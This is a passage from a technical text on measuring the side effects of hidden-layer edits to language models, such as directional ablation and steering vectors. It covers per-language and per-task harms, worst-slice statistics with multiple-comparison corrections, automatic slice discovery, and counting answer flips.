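The slices behind this comparison seem to be very small. The percentages fit a sample of about 330 words that included 34 determiners and 5 conjunctions. With those counts, correct determiners fell from 30 to 7, a loss of 23 out of a net loss of 27 correct words. The drop in determiners is convincing evidence even from a single run, but the 60-point loss on conjunctions would be only three words.

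### Languages

Deng and colleagues tested directional ablation on directions they had linked to particular languages. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For each language, they ranked the features by how much more active each was on text in that language than on translations of the same sentences into nine others.

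They then ablated the top two features for a language in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Cross-entropy rose much more on text in that language than on text in the others. The ablation formula predicts this difference, because text in other languages has little of the component that ablation removes. The size of the rise varied greatly between layers.

The exceptions also fit the formula. Ablating French features barely affected Japanese in any layer but noticeably affected Spanish in some layers. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. A tester who knows that an edit targets French can therefore guess that Spanish is at risk, and check by measuring how far Spanish activations extend along the ablated directions.

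In some layers, ablating the two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. The first-order effects of two perpendicular ablations add up, so the excess suggests curvature. For the same reason, engineers who test two edits separately can underestimate the damage from deploying them together.

A word's component along a language's direction also depends on the surrounding text. Deng and colleagues found that the Spanish feature was more active on French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences than on the same nouns alone. An edit that removes the Spanish feature could therefore affect Korean words inside Spanish text. A test set of purely Spanish and purely Korean documents would contain no such inputs.

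Other researchers steer towards a language to improve performance in it, or towards English because models usually do best in English. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) steer towards English in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*. One of their methods learns a vector $v$ that, when added to the activation of a foreign-language prompt, brings it close to the activation of the prompt's English translation ($h_{\text{foreign}} + v \approx h_{\text{English}}$). They report that a vector learned for one language transfers well to languages with similar activations and less well to those with more distant activations.

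An English prompt does not need this shift. If the edit is applied anyway, the prompt's activation moves to $h_{\text{English}} + v$, which is about as far from the normal English position as the foreign prompt's activation was before the edit, but on the opposite side. The geometry alone does not determine the loss in accuracy. But when an edit of this kind runs on all requests, English is an obvious place to look for harm, even though it is the language the edit is least meant to change.

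In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) steered towards the target language instead. They tested Gemma-3-12B in 14 non-English languages. For each language, they took the three features that differed most from the average of the other languages, combined them into a steering vector, and added it after the last layer at the final token of the prompt. On XCOPA, a two-option test of causal reasoning, average accuracy over nine languages rose from 54.50% to 65.78% when they tuned the steering strength for each language.

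Removing the top-ranked feature from each vector, while keeping the strength the same, hardly changed average accuracy, which went from 65.78% to 65.53%. But accuracy rose by 10.5 points in Estonian and 6.0 in Tamil, and fell by 7.25 points in Thai and 5.5 in Chinese. The 95% confidence intervals for these four changes all exclude zero. Each language has its own vector, so the comparison covers nine related edits and does not show a single edit helping some languages and harming others. Still, someone looking only at the average would conclude that the feature made almost no difference.

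The position of the edit may explain why its effects were so erratic. After the last layer, Gemma only rescales the activation and compares it with a stored vector for each possible next token. Let $w$ be the difference between the stored vectors for the answers "A" and "B", adjusted for the fixed weights in the rescaling. The unedited model prefers A when $w^\top h > 0$, and the edited model prefers A when

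$$w^\top h + \alpha\,w^\top v > 0.$$

The edit adds the same amount for every question in a given language, so it can only make one letter more likely across all of them. This helps on questions where that letter is correct and hurts on the others. A large net gain is still possible if the unedited model chose one letter too often, and its baseline of 54.5% on two-option questions is low enough to allow for that.

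A control by Wang and Koehn fits this explanation. They multiplied the whole activation by a positive constant, which cannot change the sign of $w^\top h$, and accuracy stayed at or near the baseline on all three of their main benchmarks. They correctly argue that the gains cannot come merely from a change in output language, because the answer letters are fixed, but fixed letters make a different shortcut possible. A tester of an edit like this one should first compare the questions whose correct answer is A with those whose correct answer is B.

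### Task types and prompt languages

In the same experiments, the effect depended strongly on the task. Wang and Koehn also ran every language at the same strength, 0.6. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for the five languages in both XCOPA and XNLI. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Language | XCOPA | XNLI |
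|---|---|---|
| Turkish | +10.50 | −10.25 |
| Swahili | +4.50 | −5.50 |
| Thai | +3.00 | +0.50 |
| Vietnamese | +7.00 | +0.25 |
| Chinese | +6.00 | +11.00 |

The two Turkish results average to a change of about 0.1 points. Mean accuracy over all nine XNLI languages rose by 1.61 points, even though Turkish accuracy fell to 37.25%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. When Wang and Koehn tuned the edit's strength on validation questions, the best value for Turkish on XNLI was zero, so the tuned method made no change to the model in that case.

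Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made a much broader comparison with an evaluation suite called SteerScope. They tested 23 methods with 15 metrics on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Most of the methods are hidden-layer edits, and the rest use prompts or extra training. Each method is meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. Eleven of the metrics measure side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematical ability, fluency, social bias and the refusal of harmless requests.

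Yang and colleagues found that stronger expression of the concept generally came with larger side effects. Any hidden-layer edit that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also had a larger composite side effect. The composite is the equal-weight mean of the eleven metrics, each scaled by its range. If one metric fell from perfect to zero and the other ten stayed the same, the composite would be only $1/11$, or about 0.09. One of the strongest edits, A-PSR, had composites of 0.11 and 0.12 on the two models. Those figures could reflect mild harm on every metric or a collapse on one. Improvements count as negative harm, so they can also cancel losses.

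Yang and colleagues checked whether their comparison with prompting depended on weighting the metrics equally. They drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. Prompting kept its position in over 99% of draws from two of them. For the third, which put most of the weight on a few metrics, the share was 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. This is good evidence about the comparison between methods, but it cannot reveal damage to a particular subset of inputs, because each metric is averaged over prompts and concepts before the weights are applied.

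The separate metrics are more useful for finding inputs that an edit may harm. They ranked the methods differently, especially on the smaller model. The rate of refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or even negatively with most other metrics, so an edit can do well on knowledge and fluency tests and still make the model refuse ordinary users' requests.

SteerScope also tests the first-order account by reversing the steering vector, which flips the sign of the gradient term but leaves the curvature term unchanged. On the smaller model, some weak edits raised MMLU accuracy, and when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, some of these gains disappeared or became losses. This suggests a specific interaction between the concept and the questions. By contrast, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tried three vectors on Llama 7B, and all three lowered its MMLU score with either sign. A pure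 first-order effect would have raised the score for one sign of each vector, so at least part of that loss came from more general damage.

A tester can separate the gradient and curvature terms for a single input by measuring how much its loss changes at $+\alpha$ and at $-\alpha$. Half the difference between the two changes estimates the gradient term, and half their sum estimates the curvature term. If the gradient term is large, a different direction might avoid the harm, but if the curvature term is large, reducing the strength is likely to help more.

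In SteerScope, prompts in languages other than English are the clearest candidates for harm. Yang and colleagues treated English as the familiar case and tested the same edits on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish versions of the prompts. They call these versions "out-of-distribution" because of their language, not because the edited activations leave their normal range. The next table shows results for the smaller model. Scores range from 0 to 2, and each entry is the change from the unedited model in the same language. DiffMean is a plain difference-of-means steering vector, HyperSteer generates its vector with a second network, and A-PSR learns how strongly to steer each token.

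| Method | Gain in concept, English / other | Loss of relevance, English / other | Loss of fluency, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Prompt, no edit | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

DiffMean produced as much of the target behaviour outside English as in English, but its side effects more than doubled. Testing only whether the edit still worked in Korean would have missed this. Among the 13 methods with a clear effect on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance to the instruction more outside English than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. On the larger model, the counts were 14 and 10 out of 15.

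The prompt also reduced relevance more in the other languages, so part of this increase is not specific to hidden-layer edits. The model may have less ability to spare outside English. DiffMean's extra loss of fluency was 0.06 on the larger model and 0.32 on the smaller one, which would fit this explanation, although the edit also ran at a different strength on the larger model. The figures for "other" languages are averages over four languages, so the damage in one of them, such as Korean, could be worse than the average in the table.

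### Listing the suspect inputs

The following procedure turns these results into a list of inputs to read.

1. *Collect a pool.* A few thousand real requests are a reasonable start, with extra examples of rare languages and formats. Run the unedited model and store the activations at the layer and tokens where the edit will act.

2. *Rank by projection.* For directional ablation, sort the inputs by the absolute value of $d^\top h$. For a steering vector, sort them by $v^\top h$ and begin with the inputs that are already furthest in the direction of the push. Use the highest value over an input's tokens as well as the mean, because the mean over a long document can hide one token with a very large component.

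3. *Rank by gradient alignment.* Run one backward pass per input to obtain $g$, compute $g^\top\delta$, and sort from the largest predicted rise in loss. To avoid missing confident predictions, as the loss gradient might have done with BERT's particles, also compute the margin $m$ between the scores of the two highest-ranked answers before normalisation into probabilities. If $m + (\nabla m)^\top\delta$ is negative, the edit is likely to cause a flip, meaning a change in the top-ranked answer. The margin needs no correct answers, so it also works on unlabelled requests.

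4. *Read the top of each list.* Fifty inputs from each ranking, next to fifty random ones, are enough to reveal an obvious pattern, such as a shared language, an answer format or a rare word. Inputs near the top of both rankings deserve the most attention.

5. *Check the prediction.* Apply the edit to the top-ranked and random inputs and compare the measured changes. If the top-ranked inputs do no worse, the edit is probably too large for the expansion. Averaging $g^\top\delta$ over about ten points on the line from the original activation to the edited one usually gives a better estimate.

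For a single edit and a pool with known answers, running the edited model on every input takes less compute than the gradient ranking and gives the exact change. The ranking saves compute when an engineer has many candidate edits at the same layer and tokens. The engineer can store one gradient per input and reuse it for every fixed direction and strength, so each new candidate needs only one dot product per input. Projection needs no labels and only the layers up to the edit, so an engineer can use it to search a much larger collection of text for kinds of input that the original pool did not contain.

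## Choosing slices and reporting the worst one

A list of suspect inputs tells a tester where to look but not how much accuracy a group of users would lose. To measure that loss, the tester divides the test set into slices, subsets whose inputs share a property, and compares the model's accuracy on each slice before and after the edit. The worst-slice score, $\min_s \Delta_s$, is the change on the slice that the edit harms most. It exposes losses that the mean can hide. But the lowest of many noisy results tends to look bad even if the edit did no harm, so the tester also has to know how low the score would fall by chance alone.

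### Earlier work on hidden groups

Much of the early work comes from medical imaging. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave the name "hidden stratification" to the presence of unrecognised subsets in a dataset that can affect a model's performance. In their clearest case, a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the classifier did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients.

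In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) reported worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water. A network with standard training reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training early, the average fell only to 93.8%, while the worst group fell to 6.7%. On a set of celebrity faces, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the average from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered the worst group from 41.1% to 37.8%.

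Worst-group accuracy is computed on one model at a time, so it can miss the harm an edit does. Suppose one slice scores 60% before and after an edit, while another falls from 95% to 70%. Worst-group accuracy is 60% both times, so the tester also needs the change in accuracy on every slice to see the drop.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, measured changes of this kind after pruning, which shrinks a network by removing its least important weights. For each group $a$, they subtract the original network's loss from the pruned network's loss:

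$$R(a) = J(\bar\theta; D_a) - J(\theta^{*}; D_a).$$

On a dataset of faces, accuracy on the largest group (42% of the images) held steady and even rose under heavy pruning, while accuracy on the smallest (7%) dropped sharply. The paper's upper bound on $R(a)$ has a gradient term and a curvature term, like the approximation for hidden-layer edits, but its gradients are with respect to weights. The paper measures the unfairness of pruning as the largest difference in $R$ between any two groups. This measure is too narrow for a side-effect check, because it is zero if pruning harms every group equally.

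### Naming the slices in advance

The properties below are a reasonable starting list for a language model.

| Property | How to divide the items | Why an edit might harm one part |
|---|---|---|
| Language | One slice per language, and one for text that mixes languages | Related languages can share the directions that the edit changes |
| Task type | By skill and answer format, and by correct option in multiple-choice tests | The edit may favour one option whatever the question |
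| User group | By who is asking, or by whom the text describes | Gains for one group can cancel losses for another |
| Topic | By subject label | The edit may damage only a few subjects |
| Word frequency | By how common the rarest word in the input is | The model may handle rare words less robustly |
| Input length | Quarters of the token count | An edit at every token has more chances to interfere with a long input |
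| Closeness to the edited concept | Quarters of the projection onto the edit's direction, from the unedited model | Ablation moves the activations with large projections furthest |

The tester should write down the slices before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester can easily notice a few failures, think of a property they share, and count the same failures as evidence about that property. In JANUS, the audit procedure in *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) fix the rule for defining each group before they examine the errors. For a numerical property, such as question length, they split the examples at the median without reference to whether the model answered correctly. A tester can still follow up an idea that comes from the results, but needs new examples to test it.

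Some damage appears only in inputs that combine two properties. Sagawa and colleagues therefore defined their groups by crossing a property with the correct answer, which gives four groups in Waterbirds. A slice of all waterbirds would dilute a failure on waterbirds over land with the many easy cases over water. Crossing every property is impractical, because fourteen languages, five tasks and four length bands would make 280 slices, with only about 36 items in each for a 10,000-item test. It is better to cross only a few pairs the tester has reason to suspect, such as language and closeness to the edited concept.

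Even a well-chosen slice's score is an average over different inputs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one training method's worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed. If most of the items in a Korean slice are short factual questions, a good score on that slice is weak evidence about long Korean conversations.

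### Scoring and reporting every slice

Both models should answer the same items. For a slice of $n$ items, let $b$ be the number of answers that go from right to wrong and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. The change and its standard error are

$$\Delta_s = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}_s = \sqrt{\frac{f_s - \Delta_s^2}{n}}, \qquad f_s = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\Delta_s$. If fewer than about ten answers switched, the approximation is poor, and an exact binomial test on $b$ and $c$ is safer.

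A report on an invented edit might look like this.

| Language | Items | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,000 | 180 | 210 | +0.5 | −0.1 to +1.1 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 70 | 64 | −0.3 | −1.4 to +0.8 |
| German | 1,500 | 45 | 57 | +0.8 | −0.5 to +2.1 |
| Korean | 400 | 16 | 12 | −1.0 | −3.6 to +1.6 |
| Polish | 100 | 62 | 2 | −60.0 | −70.4 to −49.6 |
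| All items | 10,000 | 373 | 345 | −0.3 | −0.8 to +0.2 |

The last row is the item-weighted mean, in which every item counts equally. It is close to zero, and its interval includes zero. A slice-weighted mean counts every slice equally:

$$\bar\Delta_{\text{slice}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Delta_s.$$

The slice-weighted mean here is −12.0 points, which would be hard to overlook. Slice weighting stops a large slice from dominating the average, and it suits an operator who cares equally about every language. It also gives more influence to the noisiest results. The 95% interval for the slice-weighted mean is about ±2.2 points, compared with ±0.5 for the item-weighted mean, and almost all of the extra width comes from the 100 Polish items.

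The slice-weighted mean would have fallen much less with more languages. If there were 50 and the other 49 had not changed on average, the Polish loss would lower the mean by only 1.2 points. A gain of about 1.2 points in each of the others would hide the loss completely, as gains in other languages hid the Turkish loss in Wang and Koehn's XNLI mean. A useful report therefore gives the item-weighted mean, the worst slice, the full table and the number of slices the tester examined.

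### How chance produces a bad worst slice

Suppose an edit does no systematic harm, and the test has 50 slices of 100 items. In each slice, 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong at random, with equal odds in each direction. The standard deviation of a slice's measured change in accuracy is $\sqrt{0.10/100} \approx 0.032$, or 3.2 points. The lowest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected drop in the worst slice is about 7 points.

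Someone who reported "a 7-point loss in Tamil" from such a test would be describing noise. Reporting a 95% interval around the Tamil result would not prevent the mistake. Each interval has about a 2.5% chance of lying wholly below zero by chance alone, so the probability that at least one of the 50 does is $1 - 0.975^{50} \approx 0.72$.

The expected worst score depends on the number and size of the slices as well as on the edit. With 10 slices of 100 items it would be about −5 points, and with 200 slices of 100 items about −9. With 50 slices of 400 items it would be about −3.6. Worst-slice scores from two papers are therefore not comparable if the papers used different numbers or sizes of slices. If slices within a test vary in size, the worst score tends to come from a small one, because scores on small slices vary most.

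Selection also exaggerates real losses, because a slice is more likely to come out worst if bad luck adds to the harm the edit did. Results from Repantis and colleagues fit this pattern. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables, using half of the questions to find properties associated with errors and the other half to check them. Six properties passed both stages. The three with the largest differences in error rate in the first half all had smaller differences in the second (67 percentage points became 48, 55 became 42, and 44 became 34), while the other three all had larger ones. Each half had only 80 questions and five of the six properties overlapped, so these results illustrate the bias more than they measure it.

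### Fresh samples, corrections and shrinkage

The most convincing remedy is to collect new items that fit the definition of the worst slice from the first test, then score both models on them. Because the tester did not use these items to choose the slice, their average change is an unbiased estimate of the slice's change. Pooling them with the original items would bring back part of the bias.

Confirming several of the worst slices makes it less likely that real damage is missed. Suppose that, in the 50-slice example, the edit lowers one slice's score by 10 points on top of the random switching. That slice would come out worst only about three times in four, but it would be among the worst five about nine times in ten.

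A correction for multiple comparisons uses the original data. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of slices. With 50 slices and a total rate of 5%, each slice is tested at the 0.1% level. For a one-sided test on a slice of 100 items, the tester then reports a loss only if the change is below about −9.8 points.

Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be if slices overlap, as "Korean" and "long inputs" do. A permutation test allows for the overlap:

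1. Give each item's change a random sign, so that a loss becomes a gain half of the time.
2. Recompute every slice's change, divide it by its standard error, and record the lowest result.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report a loss only if the real result is lower than 95% of the recorded ones.

Dividing by the standard error keeps the smallest slices from setting the threshold for all the others. This test checks whether any slice got worse. The tester can instead check whether some slice did worse than the rest by keeping the signs and shuffling the changes among the items, much as Repantis and colleagues shuffle errors among examples.

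If the tester wants a list of slices to investigate and can tolerate a few false entries, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is better. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$, and selects the first $k$ slices. Under standard conditions, this keeps the expected share of false entries at or below $q$.

Repantis and colleagues tested how well a statistical correction works when combined with a check on fresh examples. They shuffled the errors in simulated audits so that any pattern found would be false. With 41 candidate properties, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction selected at least one property in 4.6% of audits, and a check on separate examples reduced this to 1.4%. Their own method, which sets its threshold using randomly shuffled copies of the properties, selected at least one in 23.0% of audits without the check and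 8.5% with it.

Shrinkage gives a more realistic estimate of each slice's change by pulling noisy results towards the overall mean:

$$\tilde\Delta_s = \bar\Delta + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_s^2}\,(\Delta_s - \bar\Delta).$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true changes across slices. An estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the measured changes minus their average squared standard error. If the measured changes for slices of 100 items have a standard deviation of 5 points and an average squared standard error of 10, then $\tau^2 = 25 - 10 = 15$. With an overall mean of −1, a measured change of −12 shrinks to −7.6. The same measured change from 25 items would shrink to −4.0.

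Shrinkage works well when many slices differ by moderate amounts, but it can hide the damage when an edit badly harms one slice and leaves the rest alone. If one slice out of 50 truly lost 10 points and the others lost nothing, $\tau^2$ would be about 2, and the formula would reduce a measured loss of 10 points to about 1.8. Shrinkage is therefore useful for deciding which slices to retest first, but a small shrunken estimate doesn't show that a slice is undamaged.

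### How many items a slice needs

To detect a true change $\Delta$ in a slice where a share $f$ of the answers switch between right and wrong, the tester needs approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{f} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{f-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

items. The constant $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 slices, $z_\alpha$ rises to 3.29. The table gives the number of items for a 10-point loss, rounded to the nearest ten.

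| Answers that switch, including the loss | One slice, named in advance | Each of 50 slices, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 170 |
| 20% | 150 | 340 |
| 30% | 230 | 510 |

The middle row applies to an edit that causes a 10-point loss in addition to 10% random switching. A test on a slice of 100 items would detect that loss about 60% of the time without a correction and about 14% of the time with one. If the two models answered different questions and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the tester would need about 290 questions for each model to detect the drop, even without a correction.

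Testing in two stages takes far fewer items. Testing all 50 slices on 340 items each takes 17,000 items. Starting with 100 per slice, then collecting 230 new items for each of the worst five and correcting for five slices in the second stage, takes 6,150. The chance of catching the damaged slice drops from 80% to about 72%.

Small tests can easily miss serious harm. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues with 80 examples in each stage, JANUS confirmed a true 10-point difference in only 3.3% of runs. The difference had to be 36 or 37 points for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of runs. The simulations compared error rates inside and outside a group, which is noisier than a before-and-after comparison because the two sets contain different questions. With 40 questions in each set and an error rate of 40%, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points. It is 5 points for a before-and-after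 change on 40 questions when 10% of the answers switch at random. Even so, "no slice showed a significant loss" means little unless the report also gives the smallest loss that the test could have detected.

A minimum slice size keeps very noisy results out of the worst-slice score, but it can also remove the slices that matter most. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. Both differences were statistically significant. A minimum of 100 cases would have removed both slices from the report. A tester should list any slice that falls below the minimum, read the answers that changed in it, and collect more items for it if a loss there would be serious.

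### Finding slices without labels

All of this requires labels that assign each item to a slice, and the available labels may not match the damage. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the metadata developers have. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two manual solutions. An expert can label the test set in more detail, but this catches only the subsets the expert thought of. An expert can also read the errors and look for a pattern, which is how the team discovered the role of chest drains. After an edit, the errors to read are the answers that switched from right to wrong.

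Automatic slice discovery tries to do this at scale. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the goal as finding a slice whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set threshold and whose members are as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. Most methods represent each input as a vector, called an embedding, so that similar inputs are close together, and then look for clusters with many errors. Someone testing an edit can instead look for clusters where the loss rose sharply or many answers switched.

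*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large test of methods for finding slices. It used 1,235 test cases built from photographs, medical images and brain recordings. Each case had a model and at least one known slice on which the model performed badly. The paper's method, also called Domino, fits a mixture model to the embeddings, true labels and predictions together, so that each cluster tends to contain similar inputs with the same kind of error. It identified 36% of the known slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

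At that success rate, a search that finds nothing is weak reassurance. A tester might start out thinking there is an even chance that an edit has damaged some hidden slice. If the method finds 36% of such slices and never raises a false alarm, an empty result lowers that probability only to about 39%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give practitioners a false sense of security.

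The choice of embedding matters. On natural images, the trained classifier's own activations scored nearly 15 points below embeddings from general-purpose image models. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason. Training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so its activations may not separate inputs that differ in that way. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had mixed results when they clustered a classifier's features with k-means, which groups points by distance alone. The clusters separated X-rays with and without chest drains fairly well. Drains were present in 84% of the collapsed-lung cases in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. On a second dataset, the clusters did not usefully separate the known subsets. A tester of a language model could cluster once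 with an independent text embedding and once with the unedited activations at the edited layer, which contain the direction the edit changes.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between methods when it compared them on four image datasets, each with two known error slices. The scores below are for ordinary networks and show precision at 10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical inputs that belong to the known slice. Each slice is scored using its best-matching cluster.

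| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00, but it works only on concept bottleneck models, not on ordinary language models. The scores in the table also overstate how well a tester without labels would do, because such a tester could not tell which cluster best matches the known slice. The ten most typical inputs can be unrepresentative of their cluster. For Domino on Waterbirds, about half of them belonged to the known slice, but only 5% of the whole cluster did. Precision at 10 also doesn't measure how much of the slice a method recovered. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that earlier work mainly reports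 precision because recall depends heavily on how one matches predicted slices to known ones.

People then have to interpret the clusters, and they often misread them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of images and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on the object class as a whole. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino's clusters, 49% for those of another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random samples of errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

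A description that fitted more of the images in a cluster was no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that these methods select the high-error images within a group, so the cluster overstates the error rate of the whole group. The same selection bias would affect clusters of changes. If a cluster seems to consist of legal questions that the edit broke, the tester needs a fresh sample of legal questions, including those whose answers did not change.

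All of these results come from classifiers and detectors, mostly for images. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models, which could be the edited and unedited versions of one model. The method needs no labels because the correct next word is already in the text. For each word, it joins an embedding of the word in context to the probabilities that the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder then breaks these vectors into 3,000 features. The method keeps a feature if, among the words that activate it most, the median difference in probability exceeds 0.1 or the median difference in log probability exceeds 1. Another language model proposes a description of each remaining feature, which the researchers correct or discard where necessary.

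The method found the most features between Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size, the pairs whose perplexities differed by less than 0.1. These models differed on kinds of text such as tabs, quotation marks and web markup. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B for chat raised its perplexity from 9.9 to 13.9, yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that the method found.

Tjuatja and Neubig mostly judged the features by reading them, and they don't estimate how many real differences the method misses. But they tested eight features on text the models generated, and six of the predicted differences in word frequency were statistically significant. The method selects features and measures the differences on the same words, so a tester who uses it on an edit should measure each promising feature again on new text before adding it to the table of slices.

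## Measuring the change example by example

BehaviorBox starts from the change on each word. A tester can use the same idea more simply by running the edited and unedited models on identical inputs, recording how much each output changed, and looking at all of the changes before dividing the inputs into groups. Apart from a little numerical noise, every recorded change comes from the edit.

Most of the evidence about these measurements comes from models compressed by pruning or by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. As with hidden-layer edits, average measures of the side effects can hide damage to particular inputs.

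### Flips

When a question has a correct answer, a flip can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the amount of change from its direction. With $b$ and $c$ again counting the answers that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the change in accuracy over $N$ questions is

$$\Delta = \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}, \qquad V = b + c, \qquad f = \frac{c}{V}.$$

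In the invented language report, $V = 373 + 345 = 718$ and $f \approx 0.48$. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but 7.2% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

A tester can also find the damaged slice by reading the flips. Polish questions made up 1% of that test but 62 of the 373 losses. Someone who read 50 of the losses at random would see about eight Polish questions, even if they hadn't thought to break the results down by language.

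Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) did an early study of this kind, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. Removing half the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.68% to 75.87%. In 170 classes, however, the change differed significantly from the overall change. They tested each class at the 5% level, so about 50 classes would show a significant difference by chance. The 170 is well above that, but the 68 classes they found after removing 30% of the weights are much weaker evidence.

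Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images on which the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. This comparison doesn't require correct labels. With 90% of the weights removed, the prediction changed on 10.27% of the test images, while accuracy fell by about 4 points. The affected images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Some changed predictions therefore reflect a doubtful label more than damage to the model, which is a good reason to examine them before counting them as harm.

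*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) named such changes in language models "flips". Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. The count left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 19% on one benchmark and 43% on MMLU, so a report should state which flips it counts. For free-form answers, two wrong responses nearly always differ in wording, so only changes between right and wrong are informative.

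Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random disturbance has more ways to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama 2 70B was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so wrong answers are easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of that model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became correct.

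A later audit, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), examined 1,707 published evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those, more than 7% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% went from wrong to right. The audit notes that equal counts are more likely to occur by chance on such a small test. In 17 of the 145, no answer changed between right and wrong. Accuracy is unchanged in all 145, so distinguishing these 17 from the rest requires counting flips.

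### KL divergence and total variation at each token

The tester can count flips without knowing the correct answers by comparing the two models' top-ranked tokens. But a model can become much less sure of an answer without flipping, and a small change can make it flip between two options that were almost tied. To measure the size of a change, the tester compares the two models' full probability distributions at each token.

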